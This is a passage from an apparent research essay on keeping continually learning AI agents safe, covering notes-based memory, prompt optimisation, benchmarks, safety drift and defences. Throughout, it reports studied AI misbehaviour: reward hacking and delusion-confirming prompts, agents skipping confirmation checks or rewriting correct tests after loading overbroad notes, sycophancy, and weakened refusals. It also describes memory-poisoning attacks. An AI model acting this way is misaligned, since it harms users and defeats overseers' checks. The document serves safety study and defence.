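The same calculation applies to small projects. If a paper raises the chance of a readable design by a tenth of a percentage point, less than two days of acceleration would cancel the benefit. A single paper may well cause less acceleration than that, especially if it improves only the inspection of memories and not the learning itself. But it might cause more if a large company adopts its method and builds a product around it.

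Nobody can measure these quantities in advance, so the fourth premise can't be true or false for early action as a whole. The premise is easiest to defend for work that gives people more oversight without making agents learn better, such as a tool that compares an agent's memory before and after a job. Researchers whose project makes agents better learners should be able to explain why it won't speed up the field much, or why the safer design is worth the lost time. Arguing that somebody else would have built it anyway is not enough by itself, because in that case the project may not have added any benefit either.

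### Testing a proposal

A first test of a proposal to make continual learning safer is whether it helps under several forms of learning. Saving an agent's state before each update works for agents that learn by writing notes, where it means copying some files, and for agents that learn by changing their weights, where it means keeping a checkpoint. A program that searches notes for suspicious instructions can't be relied on when an agent learns by changing its weights, but it may still be worth building because it takes little effort to build and people already use agents with notes.

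A workable intervention can also be tested now, in a trial that it could fail. For example, researchers who claim that a certain kind of character training will survive years of learning can fine-tune a small model fifty times and check whether the trained character persists. If it doesn't, they learn this before any company relies on the method. Nobody can run such a test on a proposal that applies only to an architecture that hasn't been built.

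Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible applies to the intervention as well as to the agent. A company can stop using an audit tool, and a legislature can give a technical rule an expiry date, but researchers can't withdraw a published method for better learning once other people have copied it. A proposal to publish such a method therefore needs stronger evidence beforehand, and researchers might do better to test the method privately or to publish only the part that concerns oversight.

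Finally, the proposal needs someone who can carry it out. University researchers can study notes files and fine-tune open models, but they can't add a gate (a check that every update must pass) to another company's product. A product team can add the gate, but it may have no authority over the learner that its company's research division uses. Customers large enough to bargain can insist on readable records in their contracts. Regulators can reach systems that researchers and customers never see, but only if the law covers internal use and gives inspectors access. A proposal for "the field" to adopt safer memory still has to identify someone who could approve the change and give that person a reason to do it.

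## Keeping what an agent learns readable

Readable memory is stored learning that people can inspect, understand, edit and delete. The notes files of today's coding agents mostly fit that description, so they are a working example for anyone who wants to keep future agents readable. A memory can also meet only part of the definition. Anyone can delete the note about the Hamburg account, for example, but few people could understand it. Experiments published since 2025 show that even when people understand a line in memory, they may not know what an agent will do with it.

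### Four questions about a memory

People usually call a memory readable if it consists of words. This describes only how the agent stores what it learns, not how it retrieves a memory, whether an engineer can detach the memory from the model, or whether the agent reasons about the memory in words when using it.

A notes file does well on most of these questions, but three other designs show that a design can do well on one question and poorly on another. The first, an embedding database, stores each memory with an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. To find memories for a new task, a program computes the task's embedding and picks the memories whose embeddings are closest to it. The second, a Cartridge, is further from text. When a model processes a document, it computes internal activations, arrays of numbers that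 it uses to write each later token. A Cartridge is a trained, compact replacement for those arrays, which lets the model answer roughly as if the document were in its context window. The third is a plain weight update.

| Memory | Storage | Retrieval | Detachable? | Does its use pass through words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Text | The agent opens the file, or software loads it | Yes, by removing the file | Often, but not necessarily |
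| Embedding database | Usually text with lists of numbers | A program compares lists of numbers | Yes | Often, once the text is in context |
| Cartridge | Arrays of numbers | Software loads the whole store | Yes, by unloading it | Not necessarily |
| Weight update | Changed weights | No separate step | Only by restoring the old weights or removing a separate add-on | Not necessarily |

The embedding database is weakest on retrieval. A coding assistant might hold 5,000 lessons in plain English, including the one about running tests with the safe option. A reviewer could read them all and still not know whether the search will return that lesson when the agent is about to wipe the shared database. A log of what the search returned would help explain the accident only after it happened.

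An engineer can remove a Cartridge's whole memory in a moment but can't find and correct one false sentence in it. This matters less if the company keeps the source document, since it can correct the document and train a new Cartridge. A Cartridge made from a published manual is therefore less worrying than one made from six months of an agent's logs that nobody has read.

No design guarantees that developers can tell how a memory affected an agent's answer. An agent can read the note "this customer dislikes long explanations" and leave out a warning because of it, without mentioning the note in its reasoning. Developers can make this influence easier to trace by requiring the agent to open each memory with a logged command and name the lines it relied on, although the lines it names may not be the ones that changed its answer.

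### Learning by rewriting instructions

A notes file holds whatever lessons an agent happens to write down. Prompt optimisation searches more systematically for the instructions that earn the highest score. It changes only the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task, and leaves the weights frozen. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) describe a four-step loop in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*.

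1. A program gives the working model a starting prompt, runs it on many training examples and collects its responses.
2. A reward function scores each response.
3. A second model, the optimiser, reads the examples, responses and scores, and proposes better instructions.
4. The program tests the new prompt, keeps the prompts that perform best, and starts again.

Biddulph and Carroll used an existing optimiser called GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It tries each new prompt on a small batch of examples and tests it more widely only if it beats the prompt it came from. It can use written feedback as well as scores, such as the error message when a program fails to compile. GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on particular examples even when their average score is lower, so a lesson about an unusual case can be kept long enough to combine with others.

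Since only the prompt changes, it must contain whatever the model learns. Biddulph and Carroll tested whether this also holds for bad lessons, using three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it. In the second, the model built chains of linked words and then criticised its own work, and could score better by hiding the weak links. The third rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if stored memories showed that the user tended to trust AI uncritically.

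The optimised prompt in the third setting explicitly told the model to check whether the user normally consults professionals, to debunk the delusion if so, and to confirm it otherwise. Models trained on the same reward with weight-based reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned this distinction in their chains of thought. In all three settings, Biddulph and Carroll found that a significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent cheating also described it, while models trained to cheat at similar rates described it less consistently in their reasoning. The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because the researchers chose settings in which a model can cheat without reasoning about it first.

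They then had a model delete the instructions that described cheating. Cheating generally fell, and performance on the real goal rose because the useful advice stayed in. But some of the cleaned prompts still caused a little cheating. One kept a harmless-looking instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which made the model more likely to confirm the user's delusions with pseudoscience.

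The method also misses habits that a model already has. If the working model cheats without being told to, the optimiser does not need to add an instruction to cheat. This happened in an early version of the word-chain setting, where the model was often skipping the self-criticism before any optimisation had taken place. For the same reason, a clean notes file is no evidence that an agent was free of faults when it was released.

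Evidence is mixed on whether optimised prompts can perform as well as reinforcement learning. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. However, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Their tasks included following complicated instructions and combining facts from several documents, where a page of good procedure helps a lot. Other strategies may be hard to put into words. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap in their settings by letting the optimiser see responses from a teacher model already trained on the same task with reinforcement learning.

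An agent at work rarely gets to repeat a job, so needing few attempts to learn would be a big advantage. Text could well be the better medium for the first few dozen lessons in a new job, but worse for a skill that takes years to perfect.

That suggests a compromise in which an agent keeps only its safety-critical learning in text and learns everything else through its weights. The nightly weight update could teach the coding assistant the firm's programming style, while the assistant's rules on deleting data, asking permission and reporting doubts would stay in a one- or two-page prompt that someone reads whenever it changes.

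However, the reward doesn't come separated into lessons for the prompt and lessons for the weights. Busy developers would still reward the assistant for listing fewer doubts, whatever its prompt tells it, and somebody would have to notice that signal and remove it from the weight update. Biddulph and Carroll suggest optimising a prompt against the reward, reading it for exploits, repairing the reward, and only then training the weights. This looks more practical than dividing the lessons cleanly, since nobody has to decide in advance which ones matter for safety. But it still has the blind spots of prompt optimisation, so it won't reveal a strategy that no prompt can express.

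One reader of Biddulph and Carroll's post proposes saving computation by caching a cleaned prompt's activations or distilling the prompt into the weights. Reviewers could still read the prompt, as they would a compiled program's source code, to see what the agent was supposed to have learned. They would also need to check that the agent behaves the same way with the cached or distilled version as with the prompt itself.

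### How well agents learn from text

Companies won't keep a readable memory for long if agents learn little from it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much frontier models improve over a series of related jobs. Its six tasks cover software engineering, signal processing, disease outbreak forecasting, database querying, poker and demand forecasting. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task. Every task contains a hidden structure that the model can't know from its training but can work out from experience.

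In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with cryptic table names. It may use up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that notices early that some prices are in cents and others in dollars can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so the agent also has to discard what is no longer true.

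A strong model might do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once fresh for every question. They define normalised gain as

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{experienced}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. A system that scores 40 out of 100 fresh and 55 with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The results for three of the five models they tested allow a comparison of memory systems:

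| Memory system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript in context | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Coding agent that condenses its history | 23.9% (Claude Code) | 14.6% (Codex) | – |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | – | 20.2% | – |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | – | 8.6% | – |

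The best system kept the full transcript in its context window. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for the full transcript, and gained less than half as much. The transcript beat the notepad by only slightly more than the margin of error with Sonnet and GPT-5.4, while the notepad did better with Gemini, though within the margin of error. With Sonnet, the notepad also carried knowledge across a change in the environment better than any other system.

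These results suggest that the models were poor at deciding what to write down. They don't count against learning in text, because a transcript is text too. Asawa and colleagues found that memory systems kept early, mistaken beliefs and generalized wrongly from a few cases. Poor note-taking is a problem for oversight as well as performance, because the most effective text memory in the benchmark, the transcript, is also the one people are least likely to check. A person can review a one-page notepad in minutes but won't read a transcript of several hundred thousand tokens.

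The benchmark doesn't show whether agents learn better through text or through weight updates, because Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates its weights. Their sequences contain tens of jobs (the longest has 90), few enough that keeping a transcript is still practical. An agent that works for a year would have to condense its history. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and better ones may take better notes.

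### Harmful learning in plain text

An agent can write down a bad lesson as clearly as a good one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts and reads them before new tasks. The agent used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed the same throughout. Before it had any memory, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. After three rounds on a standard set of software repairs, with its distilled strategies in context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

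This is a large drop in refusals, given that the lessons were supposed to be advice on fixing software. However, the result comes from one agent and one model, and the comparison is with an agent that had no memory. Any long block of coding advice might weaken refusals by making a request look like routine work. A control with equally long but unrelated text would show how much of the drop came from the lessons themselves.

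In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past actions and the feedback they received, using 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, a customer service agent learns from its records that refunds earn good ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. In another, a medical agent that has had success with reassurance suggests deep breathing to a patient who reports having been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had worked well before over what the user or business needed in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to include a tempting shortcut, so the figure measures how readily models take such shortcuts, not how often they would arise in real work.

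Learning through weights was no safer in the same study. Every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe, and the decline was gradual in two that the researchers tracked over time.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary office work. An agent is given a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asks the user to confirm. The user tells it not to keep asking. The agent finishes the chore and writes a note in its memory. In a new session, with that note loaded, it gets a simulated high-stakes job, such as a payment run. If it looked around, it would find a good reason to check with the user before acting.

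Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the required check in under 1% of episodes. With a note, Sonnet skipped the check in 66–81% of episodes, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35–58%. The agents had written these notes only during coding chores, but the effect was about as strong in everyday tasks. The agents also skipped checks they could have run without bothering the user. A filter for malicious content would have removed nothing, because every user request was reasonable and the agents wrote every note themselves.

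Liang and colleagues separate two ways in which this goes wrong. Let $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the lesson from a history $H$ is appropriate, $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ those that the written memory $m$ covers, and $\operatorname{sc}_\pi(m)$ those in which the agent $\pi$ actually applies it. A harmful application is a situation

$$x \in \operatorname{sc}_\pi(m) \setminus \operatorname{sc}(H).$$

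If $x$ is also in $\operatorname{sc}(m)$, the agent followed a note that was too broad. For example, "No need to check with me", said about one clean-up, was recorded as "does not want to be asked for confirmation". If $x$ is outside $\operatorname{sc}(m)$, the agent applied an accurate note too broadly. To test for this second fault, the researchers gave agents the raw transcript, which by definition is no broader than the history. Unsafe actions still rose to 10–60% for the same two models, so better note-writing would solve only part of the problem.

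Notes distorted the agents' judgement too. With notes from sessions where distressed users had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems in 55% of pairs when it believed the user had written that poem, up from 21%. With notes from sessions where users had complained about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Agents that had repaired outdated tests wrote notes that led them to rewrite correct tests. On a benchmark where a model can pass only by violating the specification, such notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5.

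Within the Sonnet and Opus families, the increase in cheating was larger for stronger models, which is a reason to expect it in future agents, but Fable 5 is a reason to doubt this. Liang and colleagues also chose later tasks outside the note's proper scope and loaded the note automatically. Their rates therefore describe what happens once an agent has loaded a note that doesn't fit its task, which might rarely happen to a real agent with hundreds of notes.

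Attackers can plant bad lessons. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document found during a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. None of the benchmarks in that survey of 116 papers tests attacks that build up across sessions. Prompt optimisation has a similar weakness, because whoever controls the feedback influences the instructions. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2026), manipulated feedback raised the success rate of attacks by up to 48 percentage points. A simple defence that highlights parts of the input cut the effect of one type of attack from 23 points to 7.

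### Can a reviewer tell what a note will do?

Memory monitoring means having a person or another model read an agent's stored notes for signs of trouble. It works only if the notes reveal what drives the agent's behaviour. Liang and colleagues had 599 notes rated for how far they went beyond what the user had said, and 93% went too far. But the ratings did not consistently predict which notes caused unsafe actions, so checking the broadest notes first would have been a poor way to find the dangerous ones.

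The line in an agent's notes that stands out to a reviewer may not be the one causing the problem. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied chats in which a user, while discussing something like organising a garage, made a passing remark that touched on anxiety, numbers or forms. Depending on the model, 78–100% of the notes that assistants then wrote mentioned the remark. The researchers tested whether these notes made assistants leave important information out of later answers, and compared them with notes from the same chat without the remark. The remark clearly increased omissions only for DeepSeek. Gemini left out more after any earlier chat, with or without the remark, so deleting the line about anxiety would probably have changed little.

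An agent can also store a note and never read it. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that had four relevant notes in its store, working tools to read them and instructions to do so. It made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the software put notes directly into the context instead, agents began to look up details, and in some runs they deleted obsolete notes. The experiment had only a dozen graded runs, but it means that an inspector who finds a good safety rule in an agent's memory can't assume the agent ever reads it.

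Correcting a note may not fully correct the agent either. In examples from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an outdated memory still influenced answers after the agent had recognised the newer one. Anyone who corrects a bad note should therefore delete the old version instead of adding the correction underneath.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a general reason for this. Limiting or reviewing a text is not the same as limiting the behaviour it produces, because a short instruction can change a model a great deal while a long addition can change almost nothing. In a case Wahi reports from a working product, a revised prompt raised the share of answers whose reasoning satisfied an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary the judge rewarded, which a reader might have taken for better writing, but the system was no more precise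 at identifying defects.

A more reliable check is for a reviewer to delete notes and see whether the agent behaves differently on risky tasks. If an agent has 200 notes and the reviewer uses 50 test tasks, checking each note separately takes 10,000 runs. Removing half the notes at a time finds a single harmful note in about eight rounds, or 400 runs. This search can fail when two notes cause harm only together, and the runs would need repeating because the agent's answers vary randomly. Being able to run this test is the clearest advantage of text over weights, because nobody can take one lesson out of an ordinary weight update and run the model again without it.

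### Using memory to improve a safeguard

The same ability to generalise from a few cases can make an agent safer. A guardrail is a separate check that allows or blocks an agent's actions. Its hardest decisions depend on local rules that its developer couldn't have known, such as which colleagues may see a client's address. Users report only some of its mistakes, and some of their reports are wrong. LiSA (Lifelong Safety Adaptation), a method from May 2026, leaves the guardrail's model unchanged and adds a structured memory that learns from these reports.

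LiSA turns each reported failure into a general policy, so one complaint about a leaked address can prevent similar leaks. If cases that look alike turn out to need different answers, it adds narrower local rules. It also limits how much the guardrail relies on a policy until enough evidence supports it, using a lower bound on the policy's likely accuracy instead of its record so far. For example, if a policy was right in both of its first two cases, a standard calculation that starts with no assumption about its accuracy gives 95% confidence only that it is right more than 37% of the time. For a policy that was right in 19 cases out of 20, the bound is 79%, so LiSA would rely more on the second policy despite its mistake.

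On three benchmarks of privacy and harmful agent behaviour (PrivacyLens+, ConFaide+ and AgentHarm), LiSA consistently beat other memory-based methods when feedback was sparse. It remained robust when 20% of the feedback labels were wrong, and it offered a better trade-off between speed and performance than switching to a larger model. These wrong labels resemble honest mistakes more than an organised attack. Someone who filed many mutually consistent false reports could build up the evidence that the lower bound requires.

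A guardrail's task is also easier than a general agent's, since a user can often say whether it should have blocked something. Few of an office agent's lessons get such clear feedback. Still, developers could adopt the practice of storing each lesson with its scope and evidence. For example, a note would read "user waived confirmation once, for deleting an unused file in this project" instead of "does not want to be asked for confirmation".

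The transcripts in *The Memory Trap* preserve the original scope, so they give a rough idea of how much this might help. Liang and colleagues found that in scenarios with a single decision, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. When the agent had to carry out a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, Sonnet acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either. Careful notes could therefore prevent many of the simpler failures, but an agent working through a long list would probably still need a check outside its memory.

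### Should there be a benchmark for readability?

Researchers improve what they can measure. The Continual Learning Bench leaderboard shows reward, gain and cost, so a system that replaced its notes with arrays of numbers and gained three points would look like progress. Adding a column for readability would show what was lost, and might make developers reluctant to be the first to give readability up.

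The main objection is that such a score would reward small differences and miss the large ones. The largest is between storing what an agent learns as text and storing it in weights. Another may be between weight changes with a simple structure that researchers can partly decode and changes without one. Developers could compete to move from 81 to 84 out of 100 by tidying the headings in a notes file, which matters little. An opaque system might even earn a good score by producing a fluent summary of what it had supposedly learned.

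The objection is strong against a benchmark that grades how clear a memory looks, but weaker against one that tests what people can do with the memory. *MemoSync* (2026), a system that helps developers and coding agents manage memory together, partly tests this. Its evaluation compares what developers believe is in an agent's memory with what is actually there, and scores the content and scope of each item separately. Scoring scope makes sense because agents' notes often apply more broadly than the requests that prompted them. But a developer could get full marks and still not know how the agent will act.

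A stricter test would plant harmful lessons in an agent's experience, let the agent learn, and then ask reviewers to find each lesson, predict its effect on a new task, and remove it without losing the useful learning. If reviewers removed 45 of 50 planted lessons from one notes file, 43 from another and 2 from a weight update, the difference between the two notes files would not matter, so the benchmark could report broad levels instead of exact scores. Biddulph and Carroll's experiments come close to testing removal, since they measured how much cheating and how much real performance remained after each deletion.

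Such a test would need human reviewers, who are slow and expensive, and developers would be tempted to replace them with language models. The test would then measure whether models can read the agent's notes, and an agent would pass even if its notes had shrunk into a shorthand that only models understood.

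## Limiting, checking and reversing weight updates

Developers can't delete a single lesson from an ordinary weight update as they can from a notes file. They can still choose which experiences the model trains on, limit how much training can change it, test the new version before anyone relies on it, and restore an old version if the new one misbehaves. They need these safeguards even without an attacker, because ordinary training can undo safety behaviour.

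### How harmless training makes a model less safe

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could break a model's safety training with as few as ten examples written for that purpose. Fine-tuning on popular collections of harmless instructions, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened the safety training, but less.

Newer open models have the same weakness. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three models on four harmless datasets in a row: general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They gave each version 520 harmful requests, and another model judged whether the responses were unsafe. The share of unsafe responses from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% before the training to an average of 36.7% across the versions saved after each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from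 3.2% to 44.2%.

Fine-tuning on a single dataset can be enough to weaken a model's safety. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on school maths problems, after which it gave unsafe responses to 80% of malicious prompts.

Bach and colleagues favour an explanation called elasticity. Main training uses far more text than safety training, so later training tends to pull a model back towards its earlier behaviour. In their experiments, the training that damaged safety most also brought the models closest to their versions from before safety training. They describe this result as consistent with elasticity, but it does not prove the explanation.

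The decline may come suddenly. Earlier research that Bach and colleagues build on found that a safe model's refusals stay intact under random changes to its weights until the changes reach a certain size, then collapse almost at once, while other abilities fade gradually. A company that watched only its coding assistant's test scores could get little warning of this collapse. But training doesn't change weights at random, and the decline that Shao and colleagues tracked was gradual.

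The effects of narrow training can also spread to behaviour unrelated to the task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. A control model didn't change in this way when it was trained on the same flawed code with requests that said the code was for a security class. The first model had therefore apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

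A coding assistant that learns from the code developers accept will also learn from some security flaws. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, because most of the code would be sound and the flaws would be honest mistakes. Still, the experiment is a reason to test coding assistants on questions unrelated to coding.

The models that Bach, Peng and their colleagues tested have 4 to 9 billion weights, and the tests mostly measure refusals of openly harmful requests. The resulting percentages don't transfer to a large commercial agent. But the decline appears across model families and kinds of training data, so a developer who lets an agent learn by updating its weights should expect some loss of safety until tests show otherwise.

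### Choosing what to learn from

When a program trains a model on an example, it computes a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to make the example's answer more likely. The size of the gradient indicates how strongly the example changes the model. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage to safety.

The method uses this to filter each batch of training data. It first discards examples whose answers the model finds unusually easy or hard to predict, which leaves about 68% of them. It then computes the gradient for each remaining example and trains on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median size, up to 20% of the batch. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses over the four training stages for this method and several alternatives.

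| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model's answers | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC, which protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA, which keeps each task's changes separate from earlier ones | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
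| Selection of medium-sized gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection also helped, so part of the gain may come from training on less data. The Llama results varied widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the new method and 28 for O-LoRA, so the difference between the two methods is hard to interpret. On a second set of attacks, the new method cut Llama's unsafe responses from 27.8% to 5.0%, and O-LoRA cut them to 10.0%.

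Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the filter raised average task scores by about two points for Qwen2.5 and four for Qwen3, and barely changed them for Llama, but it increased the computing needed by 51%. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead made the models even safer, but reduced task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The examples the filter removes look harmless. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, those with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 55 for those with medium gradients. Many asked the model to sort something into a category or give a short fact. A model trained to write full, polite answers has to change a lot to answer in one word, and this apparently weakens its refusals.

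The filter measures how strongly an example conflicts with the model's habits, regardless of content, so nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden topics. But it might also discard lessons that an agent needs at work. For example, the lesson that one firm's test suite wipes a shared database may conflict with everything the assistant has learned elsewhere. Meanwhile, the pressure to list fewer doubts could come from thousands of examples that each change the model only slightly, and all of them might pass the filter. An attacker who knew the rule could also write harmful examples with medium-sized gradients. Bach and colleagues trained only on harmless data, so their results don't show whether the filter would stop such an attacker.

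### Measuring distance from the released checkpoint

A developer can also limit how far each update moves the model. The limit has to apply to the total change since release, because small steps add up. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 updates, and a rule allows each to move it at most 0.01 from the version before. In any true distance, a direct route is never longer than a detour, so

$$d(\theta_0,\theta_{1000}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{1000} d(\theta_{i-1},\theta_i) \le 1000 \times 0.01 = 10,$$

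where $\theta_0$ is the released checkpoint and $\theta_i$ the version after update $i$. If every update goes in the same direction, the assistant ends up 10 away from the version that testers approved, although no update ever broke the rule.

If 1,000 nightly updates each moved the weights by 0.01 in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel out, leaving the assistant only about $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.01 \approx 0.3$ from the released checkpoint. But a reward that favours the same habit every night pushes the weights in the same direction each time, so the changes add up. A cap of 0.5 on the total distance from the released checkpoint limits both kinds of drift, however many updates there are.

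The assistant could reach this cap in as few as 50 updates, after which it could learn only by giving up some of its earlier changes. The company will be tempted to declare the current version the new starting point. If it did that every month, the assistant could be a distance of 6 from its original checkpoint within a year. A new starting point is safe only if the company tests it as thoroughly as a new release. Contractive updates, which pull a system back towards a reference point, and pauses in learning triggered by forecasts could keep the assistant under the cap for longer.

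Since distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, the developer also needs a measure of how much the model's answers change. The usual one is KL divergence. In plain words, it measures how badly the old model would predict what the new model writes. It is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the new model favours answers that the old one almost never gave. For an old distribution $p$ and a new one $q$,

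$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{a} q(a) \ln \frac{q(a)}{p(a)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $a$.

Suppose a released model refuses a certain dangerous request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, and an updated version refuses 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the new version from the old is 0.144. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.071. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions.

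KL divergence from the released version can also exceed the sum of the divergences of the individual updates. If a second update lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 70%, the divergence for that update is 0.154. The divergences of the two updates sum to about 0.30, but the final version's divergence from the released one is 0.78. A limit on each update's KL divergence therefore gives even less protection than the per-update limit in the example above, where the total change could not exceed the sum of the individual changes.

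*RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a fine-tuned model forgot. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning because it tended to find solutions closer to the original model. This supports monitoring KL divergence, but the finding is about losing earlier abilities, not about whether a model keeps refusing dangerous requests.

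Measurements by Bach and colleagues show why a single threshold for KL divergence would fail across model families. After training on medium-gradient examples from Dolly, Qwen2.5-7B had a divergence of 0.17 from its original version and gave unsafe responses to 5.8% of harmful requests. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Llama-3.1-8B had a divergence of 0.14 but gave unsafe responses to 15.1%. A developer who allowed at most 0.15 would have rejected the safer model and accepted the more dangerous one. Within each model family, greater divergence went with more unsafe responses, so the measure is more useful for comparing versions of one model.

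Averages can also hide a small but serious change. For example, an update might leave a model's behavior unchanged except on one prompt in 10,000, where the chance that it helps with an attack rises from 1% to 99%. The KL divergence would be about 4.5 on that prompt but only 0.00045 when averaged over all prompts. A developer can reduce this problem by measuring divergence separately on the prompts that matter most, but must first identify and collect them.

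The KL penalty in the table above barely helped any of the models, but this doesn't show that limiting KL divergence is useless. With a penalty, a model still moves away from the original if the task reward outweighs the penalty, whereas a cap would reject any update that exceeded the limit.

### Protecting refusals during training

A general cap on weight updates limits every change equally, although a change to how an assistant formats code matters less than a change to how it handles requests for malware. Peng and colleagues try to protect only the parts of a model that produce refusals and let training change the rest.

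They start from the way a network's layers work. Each layer receives activations $h$ from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights $W$, and applies a simple function $f$. If training changes both the weights and the incoming activations, the layer's output changes by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot (W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0),$$

where the subscript 0 marks the values before training and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The term with $\Delta h$ can be large even if the layer's own weights stay fixed, and the term with $\Delta W$ can be large even if its input stays the same. Peng and colleagues conclude that a defence needs to restrict both.

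The argument applies only to some limits on weights. On a given prompt, a layer's input can change only if training changes the weights of earlier layers, so a tight enough limit on all the weights would restrict the activations too. But it would also prevent much of the learning. Peng and colleagues limit only certain weights in each layer, so both weights and activations can still change.

Their weight constraint uses harmful prompts that the original model correctly refuses. They record the inputs that a layer receives during those refusals and find directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Training can change the layer's weights only along these directions, so the layer responds to the recorded inputs almost exactly as before. Their activation constraint uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many simple features, few of which are active at once.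 Training adds a penalty whenever the features linked to refusals change on a sample of harmful prompts.

On average over three tasks, this reduced the share of unsafe responses from 52% to 11% for Llama-2-7B, from 66% to 10% for Llama-3-8B, from 64% to 24% for Mistral-7B, and from 42% to 10% for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on the new tasks stayed within a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. Each constraint helped on its own, but using both worked best. A simpler defence, which mixes examples of safe answers into the training data, cut Llama-2's unsafe responses to 19% but lowered its average accuracy from 85% to 65%. Repeating some safety training after each update may therefore reduce accuracy more than expected, at least with this method.

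The protection weakened as the share of harmful training data grew. When 5% of the data was harmful, Llama-2 gave unsafe responses to 10.5% of prompts with the protection, compared with 72.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. When half the data was harmful, the figure with the protection was 31%. Raising the learning rate, which makes training steps larger, also weakened the protection, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 35% to 68%. The method needs full access to the weights, which a company has for its own models. Peng and colleagues didn't test larger models, more advanced attacks or subtle kinds of misconduct.

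Each experiment also involved training on only one task, whereas a continual learner would go through hundreds of updates. The weight constraint has an advantage here because a program computes the allowed directions once, from the original model, and any sum of changes along those directions stays within them. For the inputs the program recorded, a thousand updates are therefore no worse than one. However, the inputs to a layer can shift as earlier layers change, and the recorded inputs then no longer match those that a harmful prompt produces. Finding out how long the protection lasts would require testing it over a long series of updates.

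### What a certified bound guarantees

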